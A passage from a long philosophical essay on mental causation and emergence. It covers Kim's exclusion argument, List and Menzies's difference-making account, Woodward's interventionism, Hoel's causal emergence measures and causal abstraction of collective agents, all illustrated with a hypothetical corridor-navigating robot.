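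The principle would also rule out causes other than decisions. The charge in a memory cell depends on the arrangement of its electrons, much as the decision depends on the charge. If lower-level causes always exclude higher-level ones, only the lowest level of physics causes anything, and if there is no lowest level, nothing does. *Mental Causation and Exclusion* (Bermúdez and Cahen, 2015) discusses this problem, which Ned Block named "causal drainage". The problem suggests that something is wrong with the principle, but it doesn't identify the mistake.

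### Two conditions for being a cause

Christian List and Peter Menzies thought that the mistake was to confuse a sufficient condition with a cause. List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, define a cause as something that makes a difference. F makes a difference to G if both of these statements are true:

- If F were present, G would be present.
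- If F were absent, G would be absent.

We test each statement by considering the situations most like the actual one. One of their examples is a drug that cures an illness at doses of 150 milligrams or more. The possible doses are 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200, and a patient takes 150 and recovers. The first condition rules out taking more than 50 as too vague a cause, because a patient who takes 100 stays ill. The second condition rules out taking exactly 150 as too specific, because a patient who takes 200 also recovers. Taking at least 150 meets both conditions.

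The corridor robot's exact memory state is like the dose of exactly 150 milligrams. When A is clear, the comparison produces the verdict "A is quicker", which is carried by a particular pattern of charge. The robot would not have turned into A without that verdict, but it would have done so without that exact pattern, because a slightly different one would have carried the same verdict. The verdict and the pattern are each sufficient for the turn, but only the verdict is also necessary for it, so on this account the verdict is the cause and the pattern is not.

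An even more obvious example shows that something can be sufficient for an outcome without causing it. A man who takes a contraceptive pill will not become pregnant, but the pill is not the cause.

List and Menzies take their main example from research on monkeys. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes the intention to reach for a target. Their program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average. List and Menzies argue that if the exact sequence had been different but the intention the same, the monkey would still have reached for the same target, so the intention caused the reach. They idealise the data by treating the link between intention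 and reach as exact.

### How the higher state can exclude the lower one

If causes are difference-makers, Kim's principle becomes the claim that a state and the lower-level state that realises it never both cause the same effect. List and Menzies proved that this claim is true of some systems and false of others. Let V be the verdict and N the exact memory state that carries it, and suppose that V makes a difference to whether the robot takes A.

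1. N is the actual memory state and always brings V with it, so the nearest situations with N are among the nearest situations with V. The robot takes A in all of those, so N meets the first condition.
2. N therefore counts as a cause only if the robot fails to take A in every one of the nearest situations without N.
3. In some of these situations V may be missing too. The robot doesn't take A there, because V makes a difference.
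4. In others, a different memory state carries V. If the robot takes A in any of these, N fails the second condition and is not a cause.

So if the verdict is a cause, it excludes the exact memory state from being one whenever the effect would still occur despite some small change in how the memory stores the verdict. List and Menzies call such a causal relation "realization-insensitive". Here the higher-level state excludes the lower-level one, whereas Kim had assumed that exclusion could only go the other way.

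It can also work upwards. Suppose the robot writes its verdict to whichever of two memory chips is free, and the wire from the second chip to the motors has come loose. Without a signal for A, the motors take the robot into B. The verdict went to the first chip, and the robot took A. Had the same verdict gone to the second chip, the robot would have taken B, so the verdict fails the first condition. The verdict's being in the first chip made the difference. That state is more specific than the verdict but less specific than the exact pattern of charge, because small variations within the first chip would not have changed the route. The cause may therefore lie at a level that neither side of the debate had in mind.

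Sometimes a decision and its physical basis both cause an effect. Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, imagines that his intention to dial a phone number makes him dial and also makes his hand shake. If a different neural pattern had carried the same intention, he would still have dialled, but his hand would have been steady. The intention therefore excludes the neural pattern as a cause of the dialling, but both cause the shaking. Whether decisions or their physical bases are the causes depends on the effect, even within one person at one moment.

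### "My brain made me do it"

Neuroscientists who doubt free will often rely on something like Kim's argument without stating it. Sam Harris, for instance, wrote that when he chose coffee over tea, events in his brain made the choice and he only witnessed it. In *My brain made me do it*, List and Menzies (2017) reconstruct the reasoning as follows. An action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it. Neural states cause all human actions. If neural states cause an action, mental states do not. Therefore, no human action is free.

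List and Menzies reply that "cause" has to mean the same thing throughout the sceptic's argument. If it means a sufficient condition, neuroscience may well show that every action has a neural cause, but a mental state could still make the difference. If it means a difference-maker, a neural cause may exclude the mental one, but the sceptic must then show that the action would not have occurred if another neural state had carried the same intention. Finding brain activity that goes with a choice doesn't show this. List and Menzies are defending only one requirement for free will here, that the action has its source in the agent's mind. List treats the ability to do otherwise separately.

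Their reply deals with the brain state that realises the intention while the person acts. Harris also claims that thoughts and intentions arise from earlier causes that we are unaware of. An unconscious process that occurs a second before an intention does not realise it, so the intention cannot exclude that process as a cause in the way described here. If the process produced the movement by a separate route, the intention would have no effect on the movement, like the verdict of the robot whose display shows reasons while its wheels follow a table. Experiments on the timing and effects of intentions would have to rule that out.

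### Changing the decision while its basis stays fixed

James Woodward defends mental causation in a similar way. On his theory, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The usual rules for interventions require the experimenter to hold fixed anything that might affect Y by another route, as the engineer did when she changed the lamp but left the decision alone.

The same rule causes trouble when we apply it to the decision. The charges that carry the decision can affect the wheels, so it seems an experimenter should hold them fixed while she changes the decision. She can't, because the decision can't change without some change in the charges, just as the wording of a sign can't change while every letter stays the same. Read strictly, the rule allows no intervention on the decision, and Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that Woodward's theory therefore supports Kim. Woodward replied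 that experimenters need not hold fixed the things on which a variable supervenes.

This exemption drops the demand for an experiment that separates the decision from its own physical basis, so a critic may suspect that it assumes what Woodward needed to prove. But the strict rule would also prevent us from testing whether a gas's temperature affects anything, because we can't change the temperature while keeping the molecules' motion the same. The rule therefore provides no evidence against decisions in particular. With the exemption, the test still rules out the verdict of the robot with the display, while the deliberating robot's verdict passes.

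Woodward's theory doesn't lead to downwards exclusion, however. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, emphasise that it requires *some* intervention that changes the effect, whereas List and Menzies in effect make a claim about all the nearest ones. Replacing the exact pattern of charge with one that carries "B is quicker" changes the route, so the pattern counts as a cause, and so does the verdict. In general, an intervention that removes a higher state also removes whatever lower state was carrying it, so anything with a higher-level cause also has a physical cause. On this view, Kim's exclusion principle is false because the same effect can have a cause at each level.

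Marras and Yli-Vakkuri think that List and Menzies describe a good explanation. The statement "the cause of lung cancer causes lung cancer" is true but explains nothing, and a list of every molecule's position poorly explains a gas's pressure. "The robot took A because A was quicker" is a better explanation than a list of charges, even if the charges are also a cause. Woodward himself argues that good explanations cite causes that are "just enough" for their effects. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, doubts that this requirement favours higher levels, because much depends on which variables are compared. If we consider only two exact memory states, one carrying the verdict for A and the other the verdict for B, the exact state matches the route as closely as the verdict does.

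### A pigeon and a bet

Disputes about how specific a cause should be often use the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at all and only red things and is shown a crimson one. List and Menzies say that the redness caused it to peck, because they assume that if the target had not been crimson, it would have been another shade of red. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger (2021) changes the example so that someone draws the crimson disk at random from a box that also contains one blue disk. Had the disk not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. Its being crimson now meets both conditions for causing the peck, although the pigeon responds to colours exactly as before.

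The same thing can happen in the robot. Suppose any disturbance large enough to change the exact charges would also flip the verdict. The exact charges would then count as a cause of the route because of a fact about disturbances that has nothing to do with how the motors read the memory. Weslake similarly complains that Yablo doesn't say how the target came to be crimson, yet our judgement about the pigeon stays the same however we fill in that detail.

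Jäger's second objection is about which situations count as similar enough. In the robot with the loose wire, the verdict didn't qualify as a cause because we included situations in which it went to the second chip. If we had included only situations in which it went to the first, the verdict would have been a cause too. List and Menzies say that the context and the conventions of a science determine how far to look. Jäger replies that ordinary language doesn't support looking beyond what actually happened when the "if" part is true. Suppose Anna bets Beth that the light will come on if she flicks the switch. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth still has to pay, even though the cable was brittle and the light might easily have failed.

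He repairs the account with two new conditions:

- A cause must be required: if something broader had occurred without it, the effect would not have followed. The disk's being crimson is not required, because a disk that was red without being crimson would also have made the pigeon peck.
- A cause must be enough: nothing more specific is required. The disk's being coloured is not enough, because it also had to be red.

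Jäger excludes artificial "broader" states, such as being red or having a worm attached. On this version, a state and its realiser can never both be difference-making causes of the same effect, so Kim's principle is true of such causes. But the higher state can still be the cause, rather than its realiser. Jäger's conditions also require the cause to be stated more fully, since the pigeon must be able to move and the disk must be within reach. For the robot, the whole cause would include the verdict, a charged battery and working wheels. His objections therefore weaken List and Menzies's argument more than their conclusion that the verdict can be a cause when its exact physical basis is not.

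### Does this break physical closure?

If the verdict excludes the pattern of charge, the turning of the wheels may seem to have no physical cause. Weslake finds this hard to accept, because the evidence for sufficient physical conditions also looks like evidence for physical causes. He prefers a theory on which both levels cause the effect, and he attributes our preference for mentioning the redness to what is useful to say. Bermúdez and Cahen argue that the defender of downwards exclusion has three ways out, all of them bad:

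- He can accept that some physical events have no physical cause. Physics would then be incomplete, as it was for Descartes.
- He can require only a sufficient physical condition and not a cause. If the intention explains the movement, he must go outside physics to explain a physical event. If the neural state explains it, he must give up the idea that the event would not have happened without what explains it.
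- He can say that mental causes always depend on exactly how the brain realises them. This would preserve closure, but it would rule out the multiple realisation that made mental states seem distinct in the first place.

Menzies accepted that physical effects need not have physical difference-makers. His position is less drastic than it sounds, because the second way out is better than Bermúdez and Cahen allow. The conservation laws and the successes of neuroscience support the claim that physical conditions are enough to produce a movement, but they don't show that every detail of those conditions mattered. An engineer who knew all the charges in the robot could calculate every turn of its wheels without appealing to anything nonphysical. She would still need to compare the actual pattern of charges with other possible patterns to find out which of its features the route depended on.

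The argument rules out only the exact physical state as the cause. The coarser state of having the memory in one of the patterns that the motors read as A is also physical, and it makes just as much difference to the route as the verdict does. In the monkeys, the average firing rate that goes with the intention is likewise a property of neurons. So the argument gives no reason to think the cause is nonphysical. A reductionist could even accept all of it and identify the decision with the coarser physical state, at least within one kind of machine.

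The philosopher Helen Beebee thinks that some defence of this kind, probably Woodward's, deals with the worry about multiple realisation, but complains that recent writers have ignored a second problem. This problem is that we often define mental states by what they do. If "the decision for A" just means whatever state sends the robot into A, then citing the decision explains the turn about as well as a sleeping pill's power to cause sleep explains why someone fell asleep. For the robot, we can avoid this by describing the decision as the result of comparing 5 minutes with 8, which leaves open whether the wheels respond to it.

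### Programming for an effect

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit suggested a compromise in which lower-level physical causes produce the effect, and the higher-level property ensures that some such cause will be present. When water boils in a closed flask until the glass breaks, a particular group of molecules breaks it, but if that group had missed, another would soon have done the same. The boiling ensures that some molecules will strike the glass hard enough, though it doesn't strike the glass itself. Jackson and Pettit say that the boiling "programs for" the breaking, roughly as a computer program ensures that some event in the circuits will produce the right result. In *Program Explanation* (1990), they use this idea to argue that a property can be causally relevant without being causally efficacious, that is, without helping to produce the effect itself.

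On this model, the robot's verdict programs for its turn into A. The verdict ensures that some pattern of charge will be present to drive the motors that way, and that pattern drives them. List and Menzies also use the flask example, but they call the boiling the cause of the breaking because it makes the difference. The two accounts largely agree about what would happen in other circumstances, but they disagree about which relation should be called "cause".

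Kim replied that such an explanation has only informational relevance: we learn from it that a suitable cause is present, but the property it mentions does not itself produce the effect. Demeter (2002), in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences*, argues that writers on both sides have been wrong to treat the program model as a version of Kim's account of higher-level causation. Another worry is that the model counts too many properties as causally relevant. In the computer game Pong, a ball on the screen bounces back when it meets a paddle. The collision on the screen doesn't cause the bounce, but it may seem to guarantee that something in the computer will reverse the ball. Changing the picture alone would not change the game, just as changing the robot's lamp doesn't change its route. The program model therefore needs a test like Woodward's to separate states that matter from mere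 signs of them.

### A title to be called a cause

Kim could accept everything above about what makes a difference and still keep his view. He used "causation" to mean production, as when one billiard ball strikes another and sets it moving, and he considered this a stronger relation than one event depending on another. If the charges produce the movement in this sense, the decision does not also produce it.

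List and Menzies object that nobody has explained what production is. Kim cited the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who treated it as basic and left it undefined. If production means only that one thing reliably suffices for another, then the man's contraceptive pill produces his failure to become pregnant. List and Menzies add that scientists use controlled experiments to find what makes a difference, and call that a cause without also looking for production. *Structural realism and the relationship between the special sciences and physics* argues that the exclusion problem gets its force from a notion of production that rests on an outdated model of the physical world. This fits Ismael's observation that the basic equations of physics connect earlier and later states without any reference to one compelling the other. If there is no production in physics, the charges don't produce the movement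 either, so they have no advantage over the decision as a cause of the movement.

Someone who is sure that production is real can still say that the decision doesn't produce anything. List and Menzies defend calling the decision a cause, but calling it one doesn't add a force. The robot's battery drains by the same amount whether we describe the robot as deciding or as switching transistors, and its wheels turn no further than the current drives them. Calling the decision a cause also doesn't give the robot any power that its organised parts lack, though some theorists try to measure a causal advantage for the coarser description with a quantity called effective information.

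Calling the verdict the cause still has practical consequences. A technician who wants the robot to take the other corridor can put its memory into any of the countless states that encode "B is quicker", but changing the charges without changing the verdict will not redirect the robot.

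## Does describing a system as an agent add causal power, or only summarise it?

Some theorists think that the corridor robot's verdict has more causal power than the exact pattern of charge that carries it, and that we can measure the difference in bits. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed such a measure in 2013, and used the term "causal emergence" for cases in which a coarse description of a system scores higher than the detailed one. Describing a machine as an agent is one kind of coarse description, so their theory might show that such descriptions capture causal power that a list of parts leaves out.

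### Measuring causal strength in bits

Their measure, effective information, comes from an imagined experiment. An experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often, however rarely it would enter them by itself, and records which state comes next. The score is the amount that the state she set tells her about the next one. Let H be the uncertainty about the next state in bits, which is log<sub>2</sub> n when n states are equally likely. Then

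effective information = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the state she set).

Consider a system with four states. When it is in state 1, 2 or 3, its next state is 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, and when it is in state 4, it always stays there.

- Over all the trials, the four states come next equally often, so the uncertainty about the next state is log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits.
- After she sets state 1, 2 or 3, log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain. After she sets state 4, none remains. The average is 3/4 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits.
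- The effective information is 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits.

We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state, G. G always leads to G, and 4 always leads to 4. If the experimenter sets each of these two states equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing which state she set removes all of it. The coarse description therefore scores 1 bit, which is 0.19 more than the detailed one.

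A description with n states can score at most log<sub>2</sub> n, so grouping lowered the maximum from 2 bits to 1. But the detailed description reached only 41 per cent of its maximum, while the coarse one reached all of it. Hoel calls this fraction the effectiveness. It is lowered by randomness, where one state has several possible successors, and by degeneracy, where several states lead to the same successor. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* gives the example of a gas, whose molecules seem to collide at random although its temperature and pressure obey exact equations.

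### Two different experiments

The extra 0.19 bits come from a difference between the two experiments. Dividing the trials equally among four states puts the system in state 4 a quarter of the time, whereas dividing them equally between G and 4 puts it there half of the time. To compare like with like, we can set the detailed states with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, which match the coarse experiment:

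- The uncertainty about the next state is (3 × 1/6 × log<sub>2</sub> 6) + (1/2 × log<sub>2</sub> 2) ≈ 1.79 bits.
- The average uncertainty that remains is 1/2 × log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 0.79 bits.
- The effective information is 1 bit.

The coarse description no longer has an advantage. This is true of any system, because grouping states can discard information about which states followed which but can't create any. With matching interventions, a coarse description can therefore at best equal the detailed one.

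The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised an objection of this kind in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. Hoel wrote him a five-page response, but Aaronson stood by his post. In *a primer on causal emergence*, Hoel attributed the criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory.

Hoel defends using different weights at different levels. If the weights had to match, he argues, we couldn't test whether a light switch controls a bulb without weighting each position of the switch by the number of atoms involved. That is a good reason to let each level have its own experiment. But the scores then measure different things, so a higher score for the coarse description does not show that it has more power over the same outcome.

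### The revised theory

Hoel has since agreed that causal emergence should not depend on equal weights. He rebuilt the theory on two simpler quantities, sufficiency and necessity, in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), and published a revised version in 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity*. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given that cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when other states take the cause's place. According to *Consilience in Causation*, more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields can all be higher at a coarse level, and effective information is the most conservative of the measures examined.

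The new theory no longer multiplies by the maximum of log<sub>2</sub> n bits, and one version of its score is simply the effectiveness. For the four-state system, the results are:

| Description | How often each state is set | Effective information | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 1/4 each | 0.81 bits | 0.41 |
| Four states | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| Two states | 1/2 each | 1 bit | 1.00 |

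The coarse description now scores higher even when the interventions match, but the last two rows contain the same 1 bit of information about what happens next. The detailed description scores lower because that bit is only half of what four states could convey. So the coarse description has fewer distinctions that don't affect what happens next, but it doesn't give anyone more control over the system.

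The corridor robot has no randomness to average away, but its memory can be degenerate, meaning that several patterns of charge can carry the same verdict. Suppose four patterns carry verdict A and four carry verdict B, and a circuit regularly rewrites each one as a standard pattern for its verdict. The effective information is 1 bit whether we set patterns or verdicts, so there is no emergence under the 2013 theory. On the revised score, the patterns get 1/3 and the verdict gets 1. List and Menzies called the verdict the cause because it is necessary for the turn into A while the exact pattern is not, and the revised score quantifies this difference. It therefore supports the claim that the verdict is the cause, but not the claim that the robot has a power that its organised parts lack.

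Hoel accepts that the coarse levels in his models reduce completely to the detailed ones, but he holds that their gains in sufficiency and necessity do not. He no longer thinks that a higher level excludes a lower one, and now divides a system's total score among its levels. In one of his eight-state examples, the total is 0.41. The most detailed level contributes 0.14, the coarsest contributes 0.18, and the levels between them contribute the rest. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) argue that even simple systems can have a hierarchy of contributing levels.

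The theory also implies that emergence disappears if nothing is random and no two states share a successor. Newtonian physics describes a closed system this way, since its later states fix its earlier ones. If we described the robot and all its surroundings down to the last particle, no causal emergence would remain. Hoel replies that nobody can intervene from outside on a model of the whole universe, so such a model contains no causation at any level. This is reasonable and agrees with Ismael's view that causal claims are about parts of the world. But it also means the amount of emergence depends on how much of the world a model leaves out, which would be odd if emergence were a power of the robot's own.

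### A simulated agent made of logic gates

Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, looked for emergent causes in an agent whose every part they knew. The agent moves left and right along the bottom of a grid while blocks fall towards it. It has to catch blocks 3 or 6 units wide and avoid those 4 or 5 units wide, and it succeeds 97.7 per cent of the time. At the coarse level, it has two sensors, three internal elements and two motors. At the detailed level, it has 72 logic gates, which take four steps for each step at the coarse level. Both levels are deterministic.

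The analysis is based on integrated information theory, which Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness. The theory's central quantity measures how much more a whole system constrains its own past and future states than its separate parts do. Calculating it requires finding the cut through the system that makes the least difference. For the 43 gates inside the three internal elements, the value was only 0.032, because this cut affected just two gates. The same cut had wider effects on the coarse description, so the value was higher at that level.

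They then asked what had caused the agent to move left, which it does when its first motor is on and its second is off. At the level of gates, each motor's state has its own cause:

- The first motor's output gate turns on only if both its inputs are on. Of the four possible input states, only one fits, which gives log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits.
- The second motor's output gate was off because one of its inputs was off. When such a gate is off, the probability that this input is off rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives log<sub>2</sub> (4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits.

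These two causes share no inputs, so they don't explain why the two motor states occurred together. At the coarse level, a joint state of one sensor and two internal elements caused the combination, with a strength of 0.35 bits beyond the causes of the separate motor states. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the action "move left" has a cause only at the coarse level.

This conclusion depends on how far back we look. One step of the coarse elements covers four steps of the gates, and over four steps both motors depend on some of the same gates. When Albantakis and colleagues traced the causes of causes back through time, they found peaks of causal strength at the gates through which the internal elements send their output. By considering several gates over several steps, we could therefore describe a common source of the two motor states without mentioning the coarse elements. We would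 probably pick out the same few gates, which shows that the coarse description is a good one. Albantakis and colleagues also acknowledge that the gates are enough to simulate and predict everything the agent does.

### Does emergence help an agent learn?

If causal emergence were a real advantage, we might expect successful agents to have more of it. Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, studied this in programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. The six tasks ranged from balancing a pole to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. For each task, they combined two learning algorithms with two types of neural network and repeated each combination ten times. They tested every program at 21 points in its training, running ten episodes each time, for a total of 50,400.

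Their measure is not effective information. They recorded the activity of 64 units inside the network and estimated how much the whole set predicted about its own future that its parts did not. To make the calculation manageable, they divided the units into two groups and compared the groups' averages with the whole. They then worked out whether this measure changed over an episode in the direction that went with higher reward. A score of 1 means exactly that direction, and −1 means the opposite:

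| Task | Alignment with reward |
|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 0.99 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 1.00 |
| Walking on two legs (2D) | 0.86 |
| Walking on two legs (3D) | 0.35 |
| Walking on four legs | 0.49 |
| Surviving in the Minecraft-like game | −0.95 |

These scores compare the overall change from start to finish. From one moment to the next, the alignment was close to zero in every task. Standard measures of the network's activity, such as entropy, aligned with reward about as well.

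Pigozzi and Levin also tried to predict each program's final reward from the first fifth of its training. Causal emergence predicted it better than any single standard measure in all six tasks. But the standard measures together did better than causal emergence in four tasks, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding causal emergence to the combined standard measures improved the prediction in three tasks and made no significant difference in the other three.

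A correlation between causal emergence and reward doesn't show that emergence has causal power. Training changes both the network's internal activity and its success, so the two could rise together without either affecting the other, just as the lamp on the corridor robot's back matches its route. Pigozzi and Levin say their results cannot establish whether causal emergence drives learning. Testing that would require changing the emergence while leaving as much else as possible alone, and seeing whether the reward changed. Even a positive result would show only that a network's organisation affects what it achieves, not that the network does anything its connected units don't do.

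### Can a higher level push back?

In *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain*, the physicist George Ellis (2020) makes the stronger claim that higher levels of organisation have causal powers of their own, and that microphysics alone does not determine what a brain does. He thinks higher levels act on lower ones by changing the constraints on them. The laws governing electrons never change, but a transistor can open or close a path for current, and channels in the walls of nerve cells do something similar in the brain. When a person learns something, some of her neural connections change, and later currents take different paths. In the same way, loading a new map into the corridor robot changes which of its transistors conduct, so news about building work affects the movement of electrons.

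Ellis presents his argument as a reply to Carlo Rovelli, who argued the opposing case to him by email. Rovelli agreed that smoking causes cancer and that Jupiter's gravity affects the height of a wave on a beach in Marseille. But he insisted that Jupiter is itself an arrangement of particles, not something added to them. He imagined chess players on two planets with different castling rules. The games develop differently, but the planets must also differ physically, because the players' brains store different rules. In his view, a difference in "context" is therefore always a microphysical difference as well.

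Ellis accepts that the microphysical state determines what happens over times too short for the constraints to change. He denies that it does so over longer periods, during which a brain learns. But the constraints are physical too. The state of a transistor, for example, depends on where its charges are. If each complete physical state, constraints included, determines the next, then nothing else has to intervene, however long the period.

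Ellis replies that a brain is an open system that constantly takes in new information, so its earlier state cannot fix its later ones. But Rovelli was talking about the brain together with everything that affects it, just as the complete state that fixes the robot's route includes the porter with the trolley. Ellis also argues that even the universe as a whole does not fix what a brain will do, because of quantum chance, chaotic weather and unpredictable mutations in microbes such as the COVID-19 virus. Chaos limits what we can predict, but it is compatible with determinism. Quantum chance may well leave the future open, but Rovelli claimed only that microphysics fixes the probabilities. To refute him, Ellis would need a case in which the higher level altered those probabilities while the complete microphysical state stayed the same. He offers none, and he agrees that context never alters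 the basic laws.

His argument works better against the idea that the laws of physics explain brains by themselves. The same laws govern brains and rocks, which behave differently because their particles are arranged differently. To explain why anything has the arrangement of a brain, we have to mention natural selection, learning and other people. That explanation needs the higher levels, but this doesn't mean that they add a force or law that the particles would otherwise lack.

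### A machine with two sets of laws

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, try to give the higher level a law of its own without breaking physical closure. They begin with a proof that ordinary coarse states have no effects. Let x be the detailed state of a system, v the other physical conditions that matter, and X = b(x) a coarse state that supervenes on x. Suppose that the next detailed state depends on all three (in slightly simplified form):

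x<sub>t+1</sub> = p(x<sub>t</sub>, v<sub>t</sub>, X<sub>t</sub>).

Since X is just b(x), we can replace X with b(x), and the equation then contains only x and v. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that X accompanies the physical process but causes nothing.

To avoid this result, they add something that does not supervene on x. In their model, the coarse level consists of functions, such as neural networks that turn inputs into outputs. A list of numbers, c, specifies which functions to combine and in what order, and so defines an equation for the system to satisfy. For example, the equation XY = YX requires two networks to give the same result whichever runs first. Feedback adjusts the connections inside the networks until the two sides agree. The model therefore has two laws:

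- **Lower level:** x<sub>t+1</sub> = p(x<sub>t</sub>, v<sub>t</sub>, error<sub>t</sub>), where the error depends on both x and c.
- **Higher level:** c<sub>T+1</sub> = P(c<sub>T</sub>, w<sub>T</sub>), where w is whatever else affects the list.

Changing the list does not directly change any connection, but the feedback then adjusts the connections to fit the new equation. Ohmura and colleagues say that the law P plays the role of the "I" that initiates an action. They call the result "agent determinism" because the lower-level law alone does not determine what the system does.

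We could build a simple version into the corridor robot. Suppose it can compare the two routes by time or by battery use, and a slower process occasionally switches between these criteria. Switching doesn't change the map or the predicted times, but the robot may turn the other way at the next junction, so the criterion makes a difference to what the robot does.

But the robot has to store the criterion somewhere, and any machine that runs the dual-laws model has to store the list. If a physical state carries the list, the list supervenes on that state. We can then include this state among the physical variables and replace c just as Ohmura and colleagues replaced X, so by their own proof the list would add no causal power. If nothing physical carries the list, the proof doesn't apply to it, but then something nonphysical is changing the connections, which violates physical closure. The model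 is therefore consistent with closure only if the list is physical, and then the list fails the test that was supposed to show its power.

In a companion paper, *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025) largely accept this. They state that physical states determine how the list changes, and that we can rewrite the whole model as a single-level system that obeys physical determinism. They argue that such a description leaves out the direction of causation. The equation relating force, mass and acceleration, for instance, does not show that we can change an acceleration by applying a force but not the other way round. On this interpretation, the higher level provides causal information that the physical equations omit, but adds no new influence on the particles.

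The original proof also sets too strict a test. In the causal model of the corridor robot, we can combine the equations to calculate the route directly from the predicted times, without including the decision. Yet forcing a different decision still changes the route. A variable can be a cause even if we can calculate its effect without it, so decisions can be causes without a second set of laws.

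### When a summary is correct

Causal abstraction is a way to test higher-level descriptions without assuming that the higher level has any power of its own. It compares two procedures:

1. Intervene on the detailed model, let it run, and translate the outcome into coarse terms.
2. Translate the intervention into coarse terms, apply it to the coarse model, and let that run.

The coarse model is a valid abstraction if both procedures give the same outcome, or the same probabilities, for every permitted intervention. A model of the corridor robot that contains only verdicts and routes is valid because every pattern of charge that encodes "B is quicker" sends the robot down B. The same model would be a convenient but incorrect summary of the robot with a loose wire, because a verdict for A sends that robot down A if it comes from one memory chip and down B if it comes from the other.

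Hoel objects that this test only identifies accurate compressions and does not measure what a level contributes. He gives the example of eight states that each lead only to themselves. Grouping them into two sets of four produces a valid abstraction, but it improves nothing because the detailed description already has no randomness or degeneracy. He is right that the test doesn't rank levels, but we don't need a ranking to know whether a description of an agent is true, and a valid abstraction is enough to predict the effects of interventions.

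Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use abstraction to determine when several agents together amount to one. They apply it to models with mechanism variables, like those of Kenton and colleagues, and one of their examples is the same learning program with an actor and a critic. The actor picks whatever action the critic predicts will do best, and the critic only tries to predict accurately, so neither part aims at the reward itself. But if the predictions are accurate, the actor picks the action with the highest actual reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a valid abstraction of the pair.

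Describing the actor and critic together as one agent explains an incentive that is hard to see from the parts. Under a standard test, neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to manipulate the state of the world on which the reward depends. The pair does, because it acts like a single agent seeking the reward. That goal belongs only to the pair, but it follows entirely from the two parts' rules and the connection between them.

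Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that agency cannot appear at the higher level under certain conditions. They first set aside trivial agents. Anything at all counts as maximising something if it is equally satisfied with every outcome, so they require an agent's policy to change in some circumstances. Suppose, then, that a coarse model is a valid abstraction and that some detailed intervention corresponds to every coarse one. A decision in the coarse model is not a non-trivial agent if both of these conditions hold:

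- The detailed rules that make up the decision are fixed, so they don't respond to changes in other rules.
- The coarse model keeps all the different inputs to the decision distinct.

The corridor robot with the stored table meets these conditions if we leave its designers out of the description and keep its sensor readings distinct, but describing it this way cannot make it an agent.

The condition about inputs matters because a coarse description can make a fixed rule look flexible. For example, a table might send a robot into B if a trolley is blocking A, but into A if a person is standing there, since people usually step aside. A coarse model that records both cases as "blocked" would show the robot mostly choosing B in a week with many trolleys and A in a week with many people. The robot would seem to have changed its policy, although the table had stayed the same.

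Real groups rarely fit an abstraction exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well one fits approximately. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen gains something from her own country's pollution and loses something from the world's total. The simulation then changed some citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network learned to translate these changes into changes in the preferences of five imaginary agents, one for each country. Jørgensen and colleagues compared the resulting predictions of pollution with a baseline that always predicted no change:

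| Voting rule | Error when countries are treated as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (citizens pay for the costs their votes impose on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median of the citizens' votes | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the first two rules, a country responds to changes much as a single agent would, and a forecaster can ignore the individual votes with little loss of accuracy. When a random citizen decides, treating the country as an agent gives worse predictions than assuming nothing will change. In every case, the simulation contains only citizens and voting rules, so even a country that behaves like an agent has no influence on pollution beyond that of its citizens' votes and its voting rule.

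## Could the agent have done otherwise, and does it need to?

When corridor A is clear, the robot's decision makes a difference to its route, but the past and the laws of physics allow only one decision. Many philosophers think this isn't enough for free will, because a person acts freely only if she could have done something else. Compatibilists believe that people can have free will even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this.

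### The consequence argument

The best-known case for incompatibilism is the consequence argument, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen developed in the 1970s and 1980s. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the state of the world before anyone was born. Neither of these is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either.

Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, set out his formal version. Let Np mean that p is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The argument needs two rules:

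- **Alpha:** if p is logically necessary, then Np.
- **Beta:** if Np, and N(if p then q), then Nq.

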